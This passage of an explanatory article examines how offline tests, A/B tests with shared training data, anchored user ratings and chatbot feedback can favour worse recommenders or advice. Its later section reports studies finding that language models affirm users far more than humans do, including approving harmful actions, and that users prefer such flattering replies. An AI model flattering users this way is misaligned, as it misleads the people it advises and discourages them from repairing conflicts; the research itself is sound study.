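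They made that comparison with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and guessing would give 0 on average. On Yahoo, tau between the ordinary test and the random ratings was 0.622, so the two agreed on about 81% of pairs, ignoring ties. Stratification raised tau to 0.710 and agreement to about 86% of pairs. On Coat, it raised tau from 0.202 to 0.283 and agreement from about 60% of pairs to 64%.

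The paper reports these as improvements of 14% and 40%. The 40% figure comes from the dataset where the method works worse, and it is larger because tau started so low there. Even after the correction, the Coat ranking puts more than a third of pairs in the wrong order.

A cruder fix, ignoring the most exposed items altogether, sometimes did better. Tau reached 0.722 on Yahoo and 0.509 on Coat, where the fix meant dropping only 91 ratings of five coats. But when the researchers scored only the top five songs on each Yahoo list, tau fell from 0.599 to 0.407 with this fix. Stratification made no significant difference on Yahoo for the top 10 or top 20, or on Coat for the top 20 or top 30. Inverse propensity weighting gave no significant improvement over the ordinary test at any list length.

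### How much of this comes from the recommender?

The study estimates propensities only from the number of ratings each item received. The method assumes that every user was equally likely to see a given item, and it can't distinguish a song the system promoted heavily from one that people sought out because they loved it. Stratification may therefore reduce the weight of items that were popular for good reasons.

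The datasets also mix the system's choices with the users' own. *Recommendations as Treatments* describes how Coat was made. Crowd workers were asked to find the coat they most wanted to buy in a simple web shop, then to rate 24 of the coats they had looked at. They browsed with filters and pages, so their ordinary ratings mostly reflect what they chose to look at. The paper describes the ordinary Yahoo ratings as self-selected too. The reversals show that uneven exposure can mislead an evaluator, but not how much of the unevenness a recommender caused.

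Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, write in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that it is "rather difficult to map" the study by Jadidinejad and colleagues to real recommenders. A company knows what information its system used to choose each suggestion, so in principle it can adjust for all of it. They think problems arise when engineers ignore some of that information.

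Suppose the sleep app's tip A helps 50% of day workers and 30% of shift workers, while tip B helps 60% and 40%. The current version uses working hours to choose a tip and gives B mainly to shift workers. Of the 100 people who get B, 90 are shift workers, and B helps 36 of them and 6 of the 10 day workers. Of the 100 who get A, 90 are day workers, and A helps 45 of them and 3 of the 10 shift workers. An engineer who leaves working hours out of the next model will see a success rate of 48% for A and 42% for B, even though B works better in both groups. Comparing the tips within each group corrects the error if the app kept the data on working hours.

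Merkov and colleagues simulated such a case. For a day, a system chose its suggestions using two facts about each user. Engineers then trained a simpler model on that day's log, using only one of those facts. The click rate dropped when they deployed the simpler model. It recovered the next day because they retrained the model daily, and the newest log came from a system that used only that one fact.

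### Are random items the right standard?

Ratings of randomly chosen items avoid the system's influence, but there are few of them. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, warns that 10 or 16 random items per person may not capture someone's interests well and can make scores vary a lot by chance.

In *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to a test researchers often use, in which a model ranks only the random items that a user rated and is scored on how many of the liked ones make the top five. If the user rated ten random songs from a catalogue of 1,000, reaching the top five of those ten is roughly like reaching the top 500 of the whole catalogue. A real service shows only a handful of songs, so the test gives little information about the part of the ranking that users see.

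They tested this on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou gave feedback on almost all of 3,327 short videos. Because the dataset has nearly every response, researchers can calculate a model's true performance for these users and videos. The correlation between scores from small random samples and true performance was below 0.6 for lists of fewer than ten videos and above 0.9 for lists of more than 100. Of five models, the one that scored highest on the random sample had the lowest true score for its top five videos.

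Their correction has the model rank the whole catalogue first. To estimate performance on a list of *K* items, they take the model's score for the item ranked *K* + 1 and find what fraction of the random items the user liked score higher. On KuaiRec the estimates were close to the true values, such as 0.0245 against 0.0237 for the model that had looked best. Random ratings can therefore still serve as a standard, but only if evaluators compare the rated items with the full catalogue.

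### Newer tests of the same problem

*Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied stratified evaluation to Coat again, this time to test whether it gives the right score for a single model. The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted likes that were real with the share of real likes that the model found. The model scored 0.332 on randomly chosen coats. The uncorrected ratings gave 0.555, which is 67% too high, and stratification reduced that to 0.349.

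Stratification helped less on AUC, the probability that a model scores a liked coat above a disliked one. AUC was 0.791 on random coats, 0.751 on the uncorrected ratings and 0.760 after stratification, which therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap. The researchers' own resampling method matched stratification on F1 and closed about half the gap on AUC.

The data also affects whether exposure changes which model performs best. Wang (2023), in *Exploring Popularity Bias in Session-based Recommendation*, compared a neural network with a simpler method that finds similar browsing sessions. In data from two online shops, the neural network improved relative to the simpler method as items became less popular, but in music data it was better by a similar margin at every level of popularity.

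The most direct recent test of ordinary logs is less encouraging. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared rankings from ordinary hidden-item tests with rankings from much fuller feedback. For MovieLens, the fuller feedback came from 51 users who said how much they wanted to see films that several algorithms had suggested. For short videos, it came from KuaiRec. The researchers varied the list length, the definition of success and how they chose the items a model had to rank.

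On MovieLens, the best design reached a tau of 0.43, or agreement on about 72% of pairs. On KuaiRec, tau was negative under every design and fell as low as −0.59, so the ordinary test put up to four in five pairs in the wrong order. The model that did best on the fuller KuaiRec feedback scored almost zero on the ordinary test. This would happen if the model suggested videos with no recorded response in the log, but the study did not isolate the cause. Parajuli and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including the lack of time order in the KuaiRec data and their decision to treat viewing time as a rating. They also suspect that the way researchers collected the MovieLens feedback favoured popular films and so inflated the agreement there.

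A newer study, *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found a milder distortion on a live platform. It used KuaiRand, a dataset collected while the platform occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one, and compared recommended and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched about 34% of a video when the system had chosen it and 13% when it was random. About 73% of the typical gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same video, as one would expect if the system was good at finding the right viewers. The other 27% came from differences in how often each video appeared.

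Most of the difference was a general rise in viewing. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 38 categories of video by average viewing, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. A rise that affected every candidate system equally would not change which one scored highest. But each category's figure is an average over many videos, so the category ranking could stay fairly stable even where estimates from the log are wrong for a recommender that picks different videos within each category.

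## Can a randomised A/B test be distorted as well?

An A/B test avoids many of the faults of old logs because it runs both versions live on randomly assigned users. It can still favour the wrong version if it measures the wrong thing, as when one test favoured a chatbot that flattered its users. Even with a perfect measure, the result can be distorted if the two versions learn from the same data.

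Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start. To treat the difference between their outcomes as the effect of a full launch, the operator must also assume that a user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people have. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails in a farm trial if rain washes fertiliser from one plot onto the next. It also fails in a test of a recommender if engineers keep retraining both versions on everyone's responses during the test, since each version then learns from what the other's users did. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

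Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, argues that most tests of machine-learning models on large websites have this flaw. Pooling the data lets engineers train every version from one database and gives each version more to learn from. Companies also run tests mainly to improve their results and may care less about measuring an effect exactly. Freezing the models during a test may not remove the flaw if they rely on shared information that keeps changing, such as a running count of each item's clicks.

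### A better version that loses its test

Suppose a new version of the sleep app tries unfamiliar tips more often. Many of these tips are poor, which lowers its users' satisfaction by 2%. But some are good, and these discoveries raise satisfaction by 5% for everyone whose version learns from them.

In an A/B test with pooled data, users of the old version gain 5% from discoveries made through the new version, without having to try the unfamiliar tips. Users of the new version gain the same 5% but lose 2% by trying the tips, so the new version scores 2 points lower. Moving everyone to it would still bring a gain of 3 points over the old version alone. If the company trusts the test and keeps the old version, the discoveries stop and the old version eventually loses its 5% gain.

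Both groups receive the discoveries, so the test measures only the loss from making them. The new version would still trail by 2 points even if the discoveries were worth 50%.

Brennan and colleagues put this into a formula. Let γ₁₀ be the benefit that a user of the new version (1) would get if everyone else's data came from the old version (0), and define γ₁₁, γ₀₁ and γ₀₀ in the same way. With half the users on each version, the test result differs from the true effect by about

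½(γ₀₀ + γ₁₀ − γ₀₁ − γ₁₁)

In the example, data from the new version are worth 5 points to either version, so γ₁₁ and γ₀₁ are 5 and the other two are zero. The error is −5, which turns a true gain of 3 into a measured loss of 2. If both versions' data were equally useful, there would be no error. If the old version did the exploring, the error would be positive and the test would overstate the new version's gain.

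### Evidence from simulations and live services

Brennan and colleagues adapted the simulation by Chaney and colleagues to study A/B tests. Users received random suggestions for the first ten of 100 periods, and then the researchers tested four algorithms against each other in pairs. One algorithm used each user's true tastes, one chose at random, and the other two relied on similarities between items or between users. The researchers compared how often users consumed something in these tests with the rate when everyone had the same algorithm.

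Pooled data distorted the measured rate in most cases, and in the worst cases overstated it nearly tenfold. The error usually shrank as more users received the algorithm being measured. This suggests that the algorithm had been benefiting from the other algorithm's exploration, since giving it more users leaves the other fewer to explore with.

The researchers also looked for the bias in a test on a recommender with millions of users. The operator had chosen countries at random and boosted recently published content there. The other countries kept the old algorithm, but their engagement with recent content also rose. It rose more where people's earlier viewing had overlapped more with that of the boosted countries. Among the boosted countries, overlap made almost no difference. One would expect this pattern if the boost produced data on recent content that the old algorithm then used.

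This is fairly good evidence that data leaked between the groups, but weaker evidence about how much. The countries that got the boost were chosen at random, but a country's overlap with them also depends on things like its language. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis isn't fully rigorous. The analysis also doesn't show that the operator would have picked the wrong algorithm.

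Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, report cases in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* in which tests seem to have underestimated the benefit of a change. A new thumbnail design made no significant difference in the A/B tests before each of two launches, but the company found an improvement after both. Changes to ranking algorithms also showed small gains in tests and larger ones later.

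Zheng and Zhao argue that a test with few users on the new version tends to favour the old one, because the old one still produces most of the training data. They give no figures, and shared data is only one possible explanation. Creators also updated their thumbnails to suit the new design, which they had little reason to do while few people could see it.

### Keeping the versions' data apart

The table applies several test designs to the sleep app. It assumes that the benefit of the discoveries is proportional to the share of users who explore, so the gain is 5% if all users explore and 2.5% if half do. In the last row, 80% of what a version learns about a user comes from other people in the same cluster.

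| Design | New version | Old version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one version | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Pooled data, half on each version | +0.5 | +2.5 | −2 |
| Separate data, half on each version | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Separate data, a fifth on the new version | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clusters of users, half on each version | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

With separate data, each version trains only on its own users' responses, so the old version can no longer use the new one's discoveries and the test can identify the better version. But the new version also has fewer explorers than it would after a full launch. In the example, it needs more than 40% of users to outperform the old one. Giving both versions equally small groups would stop the old one from having more data, but the new one would still miss discoveries it would make after a full launch.

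Training two sets of models is also expensive, especially for a company that runs many tests at once. Zheng and Zhao say the cost can be prohibitive at scale.

Another design separates the items as well as the users. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used it on one of the largest short-video platforms. A group with 5% of users, for example, sees only its own 5% of the videos. Each video can then get about as much exploration as it would if all users shared the whole catalogue. In the formula by Brennan and colleagues, however, the smaller amount of data is still a source of error, and there is another if one version benefits more than the other from a large catalogue.

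Su and colleagues asked why ordinary A/B tests often find that exploration has no effect on engagement or even reduces it. They tested a system that reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. To avoid counting the extra exposure as a success, they counted only the positive responses a video received after it no longer qualified for those slots. The number of videos with more than 1,000 such responses within a week rose by 58.5%. The numbers of videos that passed thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million responses within three months rose by about half.

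They then ran a separate test of whether users benefit from having more good videos. For four weeks, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. Together, the two tests suggest that exploration has a long-term benefit that ordinary tests miss. But hiding random videos isn't quite the same as failing to discover good ones, and the measure of satisfaction was a prediction based on surveys.

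The smaller catalogue reduces viewing even when nothing else changes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect in a test at the social media company Snap in which every group had the same algorithm. Two of the groups each contained 10% of viewers, but one could see content from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. The group with the smaller catalogue spent 12.3% less time viewing new and little-known content and completed 19.0% fewer of those stories. The effect on their whole feed was about a tenth as large.

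Much of this loss cancels out when both versions have equally small catalogues, but the company then compares them on a worse service than the one it would launch. Shen and colleagues estimate that each version would need 47% of viewers and creators to keep the loss in viewing time to 5%, which leaves room for only one test at a time. To keep the loss in completed stories to 5%, each version would need more than half, which is impossible.

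An operator can avoid splitting the catalogue by grouping similar users into clusters, for instance by country, and randomly assigning one version to each cluster. All the data can stay in one pool because each version learns about its users mainly from people who also have that version. The remaining error comes from what each version learns from other clusters.

Clustering users makes the result less precise, because there are fewer independent groups to compare. Brennan and colleagues roughly estimate that the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so clusters of 100 could make it ten times as large. Good clusters can also be hard to find. In the researchers' main comparison of simulated tests, clustering reduced symbiosis bias the least and separating both users and items reduced it the most, but the ranking varied with the algorithms and how sharply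 users' tastes clustered. Clustering avoided the errors that the other designs sometimes introduced by giving the algorithms less data or fewer items.

### Weighting or filtering the shared data

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes training each version on all the data, with more weight on the kinds of recommendation that version would make. To set the weights, the system records which version made each recommendation. An extra model then uses the features of the user and the item to estimate how likely such a recommendation is to have come from the new version.

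Suppose each version serves half the users, and 80% of the recommendations of a certain kind come from the new version. Training the new version then gives every record of this kind a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, while training the old version gives it a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If both versions made such recommendations equally often, each record would have a weight of 1 for both, so neither would lose useful data as it would with separate training. If only the new version recommended an item, the old version would be trained with no weight on those records and could not benefit from the new version's exploration.

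Si tested this on a simulated video service that ranked videos by predicted viewing time and the predicted chance that someone would finish them. The two versions gave slightly different weight to finishing. The table shows the results for viewing time, in arbitrary units, over 100 tests with 1.28 million users each. "Frozen models" means that nobody retrained the models during the test. The last column comes from tests of two identical versions, where about 5% of results should have been false alarms.

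| Training method | Average error | Standard deviation across tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| Frozen models | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Separate data | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Weighted data | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Separate data removed most of the average error, but made the results of individual tests vary much more. The standard calculation of uncertainty missed most of this extra variation, probably because it treats users as independent even though everyone in a group depends on the same model. Weighting did better on both counts, but when the outcome was the share of short videos, it still gave false alarms in 45% of tests, compared with 94% for separate data and 4% for pooled data.

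Si acknowledges that the method still requires two full models. Brennan and colleagues add that a real service may find it hard to estimate how likely each version was to make a recommendation.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler compromise, tried at the advertising company Dable, whose system bids in automated auctions for advertising space. When retraining the new version, the researchers kept a record from the old one only if the new version would have chosen a similar advertisement and bid not much less. In a simulation, this kept about a fifth of the old version's records and brought the new version closer to a model trained without interference than either pooled or separate data did.

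Their live test is less convincing. It covered one advertiser, and the final comparison lasted three days. The cost per click in local currency was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 with pooled data, 10.74 with separate data, and 20.02 and 24.94 with two versions of the filter. The filters came closer to the reference model, but the differences could be due to chance because the 95% intervals were wide, from 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference model and from 5.95 to 20.08 for pooled data.

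### When does the test still pick the better version?

An operator choosing between two versions can tolerate some error as long as the better one still wins, but Jeunen showed that sharing data between versions can change how they rank. In a simulation, five algorithms chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%. One algorithm, which picked an item at random some of the time, came last when all five shared their data but second when each learned only from its own.

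Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when such reversals happen. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a set of options and learns from the results. The researchers measure its performance by regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what the best option would have given. In their model of an A/B test, users arrive in pairs, each pair is split at random between the two algorithms, and both algorithms have access to all earlier results.

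A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, which is how the sleep app could get stuck on tip A. Because a greedy algorithm used on its own can get stuck this way, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, *T*. A well-balanced algorithm keeps testing the alternatives, but less and less often, and its regret grows only in proportion to log *T*.

When a greedy algorithm and an exploring algorithm share data, the greedy one learns from the other's exploration without doing any itself. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. The greedy algorithm wins the test even though it would do much worse alone.

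The result is different if one algorithm is worse because it explores too much. Shared data can't fix that, because the algorithm keeps trying poor options after the answer is clear. Li and colleagues prove that the test still favours the better algorithm in this case for two standard families of exploring algorithms.

In the sleep app, tip A helps 50% of people and tip B helps 60%. A greedy version of the app shows every user the current leader, while an exploring version shows a random tip to 10% of its users and the current leader to the rest. After a long test with shared data, both versions have learned that B is better. The greedy version now shows B to everyone and helps 60% of its users. The exploring version still shows A to 5% of its users, so it helps 59.5% and loses the test.

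On its own, however, the greedy version gets stuck on A in at least 12% of runs and so helps at most 58.8% of users on average, which makes the exploring version the better choice. If the exploring version were instead tested against one that showed random tips to half its users, that rival would help 57.5% of users in the long run, with or without shared data, and the test would correctly reject it.

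Operators usually don't know in advance which case they are in. Many companies already move traffic to a new version gradually, and Li and colleagues suggest using this process as a check. If moving more users to the apparent winner worsens the average outcome across all users, the winner may have been benefiting from the other version's exploration. In the example where exploration lowers the outcome by 2% and discoveries raise it by up to 5%, the old version appears to win. But raising its share of users from 50% to 80% would cut the average gain across both groups from 1.5% to 0.6%.

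The theory shows that the average must get worse at some point before everyone has a greedy algorithm, but a few remaining explorers may be enough to delay this warning until almost the end. The model also assumes that the options never change and that all users respond to them in the same way. On a real service, the average could fall as more users get the algorithm because of the season, so the operator would need to rule that out before blaming the apparent winner.

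## Do user ratings show whether advice worked?

Even if an A/B test assigns users fairly and keeps each version's data separate, it can favour the worse advice if the ratings it compares don't measure benefit. The system's suggestion may have influenced a rating, as when the badge in the sleep app leads people who slept badly to give more thumbs-up. Or users may sincerely report what they liked, but this may have little connection to whether they are better off.

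### Predicted ratings pull people's own ratings towards them

Many recommenders show a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, next to a film or product. After people watch or use it, the operator asks them to rate it, checks the prediction against their rating, and adds that rating to the training data. This check works only if seeing the prediction did not affect the rating.

User ratings could be distorted by anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, such as a predicted rating. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed anchoring when people guessed facts, such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries, even when they knew that the number they had seen came from a wheel of fortune. Anchoring may affect ratings less, because those people didn't know the right answer, while someone who has just watched a programme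 presumably knows whether they liked it.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether anchoring occurs even then. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also read that a recommender had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, but the researchers had made up both numbers. The table shows the average ratings, each based on about 30 people.

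| When and how people saw the number | Rating after seeing 1.5 | Rating after seeing 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as unfinished | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no number gave the episode 3.22 on average.

The number had a similar effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. When they saw it afterwards, it can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching, so it must have changed how they remembered or reported their enjoyment. This is like the sleep app's badge drawing extra taps without making the tip work better. The groups were too small to rule out some additional effect on enjoyment among people who saw the number first.

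When Adomavicius and colleagues described the recommender as an early version with tentative predictions, the difference shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that people give less weight to a system they consider unreliable. That is plausible, but the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 stars has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could be due to chance.

The second experiment used a working recommender, which predicted how each of 197 people would rate a programme they hadn't seen, based on their ratings of other programmes. Some people saw the true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw none. People shown a raised prediction gave ratings that averaged 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those shown a lowered one averaged 0.12 below it. A three-star difference in the displayed prediction therefore moved ratings by about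 half a star.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, which are short enough for each person to rate many. The researchers raised or lowered the displayed predicted ratings by between 0.5 and 1.5 stars. People's ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star of change, with no sign of a threshold below which people ignored the change. The correlation between the change in the prediction and a person's response averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals.

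Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review these and later experiments. One possible objection is that participants lost nothing by rating carelessly. In a later set of experiments, people listened to song samples and could buy the songs at a price they named, up to 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price they offered by almost 20%.

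### Why the prediction then looks accurate

An operator usually measures accuracy by the gap between the predicted rating and the user's rating. If the prediction influences the user to give a rating closer to it, the gap shrinks even though the prediction is no better.

Suppose someone would give a tip *r* stars if they saw no prediction, the app displays *p*, and seeing it moves their rating a fraction *a* of the way towards *p*. The app then records *r* + *a*(*p* − *r*), and the measured error is (1 − *a*)(*p* − *r*). If *r* is 4, *p* is 2.5 and *a* is 0.35, the recorded rating is about 3.5 stars. The prediction appears to be off by about one star when it was off by one and a half. A company that compared showing its predictions with hiding them could conclude that showing them had improved the algorithm.

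In the joke experiment, when the researchers raised predictions by 1.5 stars, the displayed predictions were on average 0.97 stars higher than the ratings people then gave. People who saw no predictions rated jokes 0.04 stars below what the recommender had predicted for them, so the raised predictions would have been 1.54 stars too high compared with ratings like theirs. Seeing the raised predictions therefore pulled people's ratings toward the displayed numbers, which hid more than a third of the error the researchers had added. When the researchers lowered the predictions, the same effect hid about a third of the error.

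The evidence is weaker for the ordinary errors of a working recommender. If every rating moved 35% of the way towards the prediction, the spread of the errors should shrink by 35% when people see the recommender's unaltered predictions. In the joke experiment, the standard deviation fell only from 1.07 to 0.97, and in the experiment with the working television recommender it was 0.94 without predictions and 0.96 with them. The comparison is rough, partly because only about half of the participants rated any jokes without a prediction, but it suggests that showing people unaltered predictions may make those predictions look only slightly more accurate.

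The pull can also change which advice seems best. Suppose the sleep app displays 4.5 stars for tip A and 3 for tip B, but users who hadn't seen those ratings would give A 3.5 and B 3.8. With a pull of 0.35, A receives 3.85 and B 3.52, so the worse tip gets the higher rating.

This error could correct itself. If the app showed those averages to a new group of people, the next ratings would be about 3.62 for A and 3.70 for B, which ranks them correctly. Each new round of ratings removes 65% of the remaining distortion, as long as the app uses only the newest ratings and gets enough of them for both tips.

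A real recommender has a harder task, because it uses each person's ratings to predict what they and others will think of different items, and it keeps making new errors. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, simulated a system that retrains on ratings its predictions have influenced. Over time, the predictions became less accurate and the simulated users consumed less relevant and less varied items. Stronger influence did disproportionately more damage, and the effects were worse for less popular items. The researchers could measure the loss of accuracy because they knew how the simulated users would have rated items without this influence, whereas an operator sees only the influenced ratings.

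### Attempts to remove the pull

Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying a predicted rating, all similar to designs in commercial use. None completely removed the prediction's influence on people's own ratings. When people answered on a numerical scale of one to five stars, graphical displays influenced them less than numerical ones did, probably in part because a number is easier to copy when the answer uses the same scale. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because star ratings also influenced how many cents people would pay for a song.

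Replacing the personal prediction with the average rating from other users didn't help either. In an experiment with jokes, averages influenced users' ratings about as much as personal predictions did, and showing both together had about the same effect as showing one.

When the researchers gave people lists of top recommendations, the lists with predicted ratings pulled people's own ratings as before, but the lists without them had no detectable effect. The pull therefore seems to come mainly from the displayed rating. A service that only puts items in order may largely avoid it, although the order still determines which items people rate.

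Zhou and colleagues found that if an operator keeps displaying predicted ratings, correcting users' ratings afterwards is unlikely to work with past ratings alone. They propose collecting extra information to make the correction. A 3.5-star rating could come from someone who felt exactly that, or from someone who would have given 4 stars without seeing a low prediction.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to advice. The experiments mostly measured ratings within minutes, while someone who tries a sleep tip may rate it weeks later. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research had examined how long the effect lasts. They also leave open whether text can have the same effect as a number. This matters because a chatbot rarely predicts a star rating but may well tell someone that a tip should help. A similar worry arises in medicine when a doctor sees an AI system's reading before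 recording their own.

### People prefer replies that take their side

Removing every displayed number would still leave the question of what a rating measures. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate its user more than it should. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done or planned to do, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used three sets of messages:

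- 3,027 general requests for advice, where humans approved in 39% of cases and the models' rate was 48% higher;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they did, and where the models approved in 51%;
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, where the models approved in 47%.

The paper summarises this as models affirming users 49% more often than humans do. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase over the human rate of zero in the Reddit posts is undefined. That rate is zero because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned.

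The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests explicitly approved or disapproved. Among the replies that did, models sided with users much more often than the human judges did.

In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned whether highly rated online comments and expert answers are a suitable human standard. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play, since an editor and a neutral adviser should agree with someone to different degrees. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the dispute. They got similar results with judgments from paid online workers, but acknowledged that the asker's friends might have answered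 differently.

The experiments don't depend on that standard in the same way, because they compare two kinds of AI reply. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The supportive chatbot approved about as often as leading commercial models.

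The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What participants reported | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
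| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic replies more and often described them as objective or fair. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

An operator who ran the third experiment as an A/B test would choose the sycophantic chatbot whether they measured perceived quality or intention to return, both of which companies commonly use. Testing more users would only make the operator more confident in that choice.

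In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Participants who were told a person wrote it rated it 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust. But the label made no significant difference to the reply's influence, measured by how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends.

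It is less certain whether the sycophantic replies left people worse off. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so reluctance to apologise looks like a poor result. In the real conflicts, no outsider heard both sides, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers asked about intentions directly after the conversation and didn't follow up to see who made peace.

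The study had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from flattery making people more stubborn, from criticism making them more conciliatory, or from both. People may also have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed praise. Whichever explanation is right, participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to repair the relationship.

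Cheng and colleagues think that training on user ratings has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic. They showed experimentally why this might happen, but they did not retrain a model on the participants' ratings to test whether it does.

### Advice that people follow without lasting benefit

A company might try to measure real benefit more closely by asking whether people acted on the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested this in a trial with 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Each had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered further questions two to three weeks later.

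The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The chatbot's instructions varied between these groups in how much they stressed safety, whether they called for specific and practical advice, and whether they included personal details about the participant. In the ninth, the control group, people chatted about a hobby or interest.

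About 95% of participants completed the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

The researchers measured well-being by combining answers to about ten questionnaires about mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and similar subjects. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, by 0.09 on the combined scale. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

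The chatbot would look more successful to an operator who had only the records of people who asked for advice. Three-quarters of users followed its suggestions. When asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", those who had followed suggestions gave a score about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't followed any. Their well-being had also improved more.

This pattern is much less impressive given the control group, where people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also gave a score about one point higher than those who didn't. Their well-being had improved at least as much. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. The question probably also widens the gap, since someone who followed no advice has little reason to say that it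 helped.

Without a control group, an operator might also wrongly blame the chatbot's advice when users with personal problems get worse. At the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of people in each group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, including the group that had talked about their hobbies.

In one comparison, ratings were consistent with the lasting effect on well-being. People who discussed a problem and people who discussed a hobby gave similar answers, on average, about whether the advice had made them feel better, and there was no lasting difference in their well-being. But the share of people who followed the advice would have misled an operator, because it was 16 percentage points higher for personal advice without any matching gain in well-being.

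The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped equally, or not at all. Participants reported their own actions and feelings. A single conversation is also weak evidence of what months of regular use would do. The researchers had added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies. As in the experiments on sycophancy, nobody retrained the chatbot on the responses.

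### When ratings and benefit agree

Luettgau and colleagues did find one change that improved several measures together, which was giving the chatbot personal details about the participant. With those details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them. Well-being at the follow-up was also 0.05 higher (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). People who followed the advice scored 1.09 points higher for feeling better than people who didn't when the chatbot had the details, and 0.90 points higher when it lacked them.

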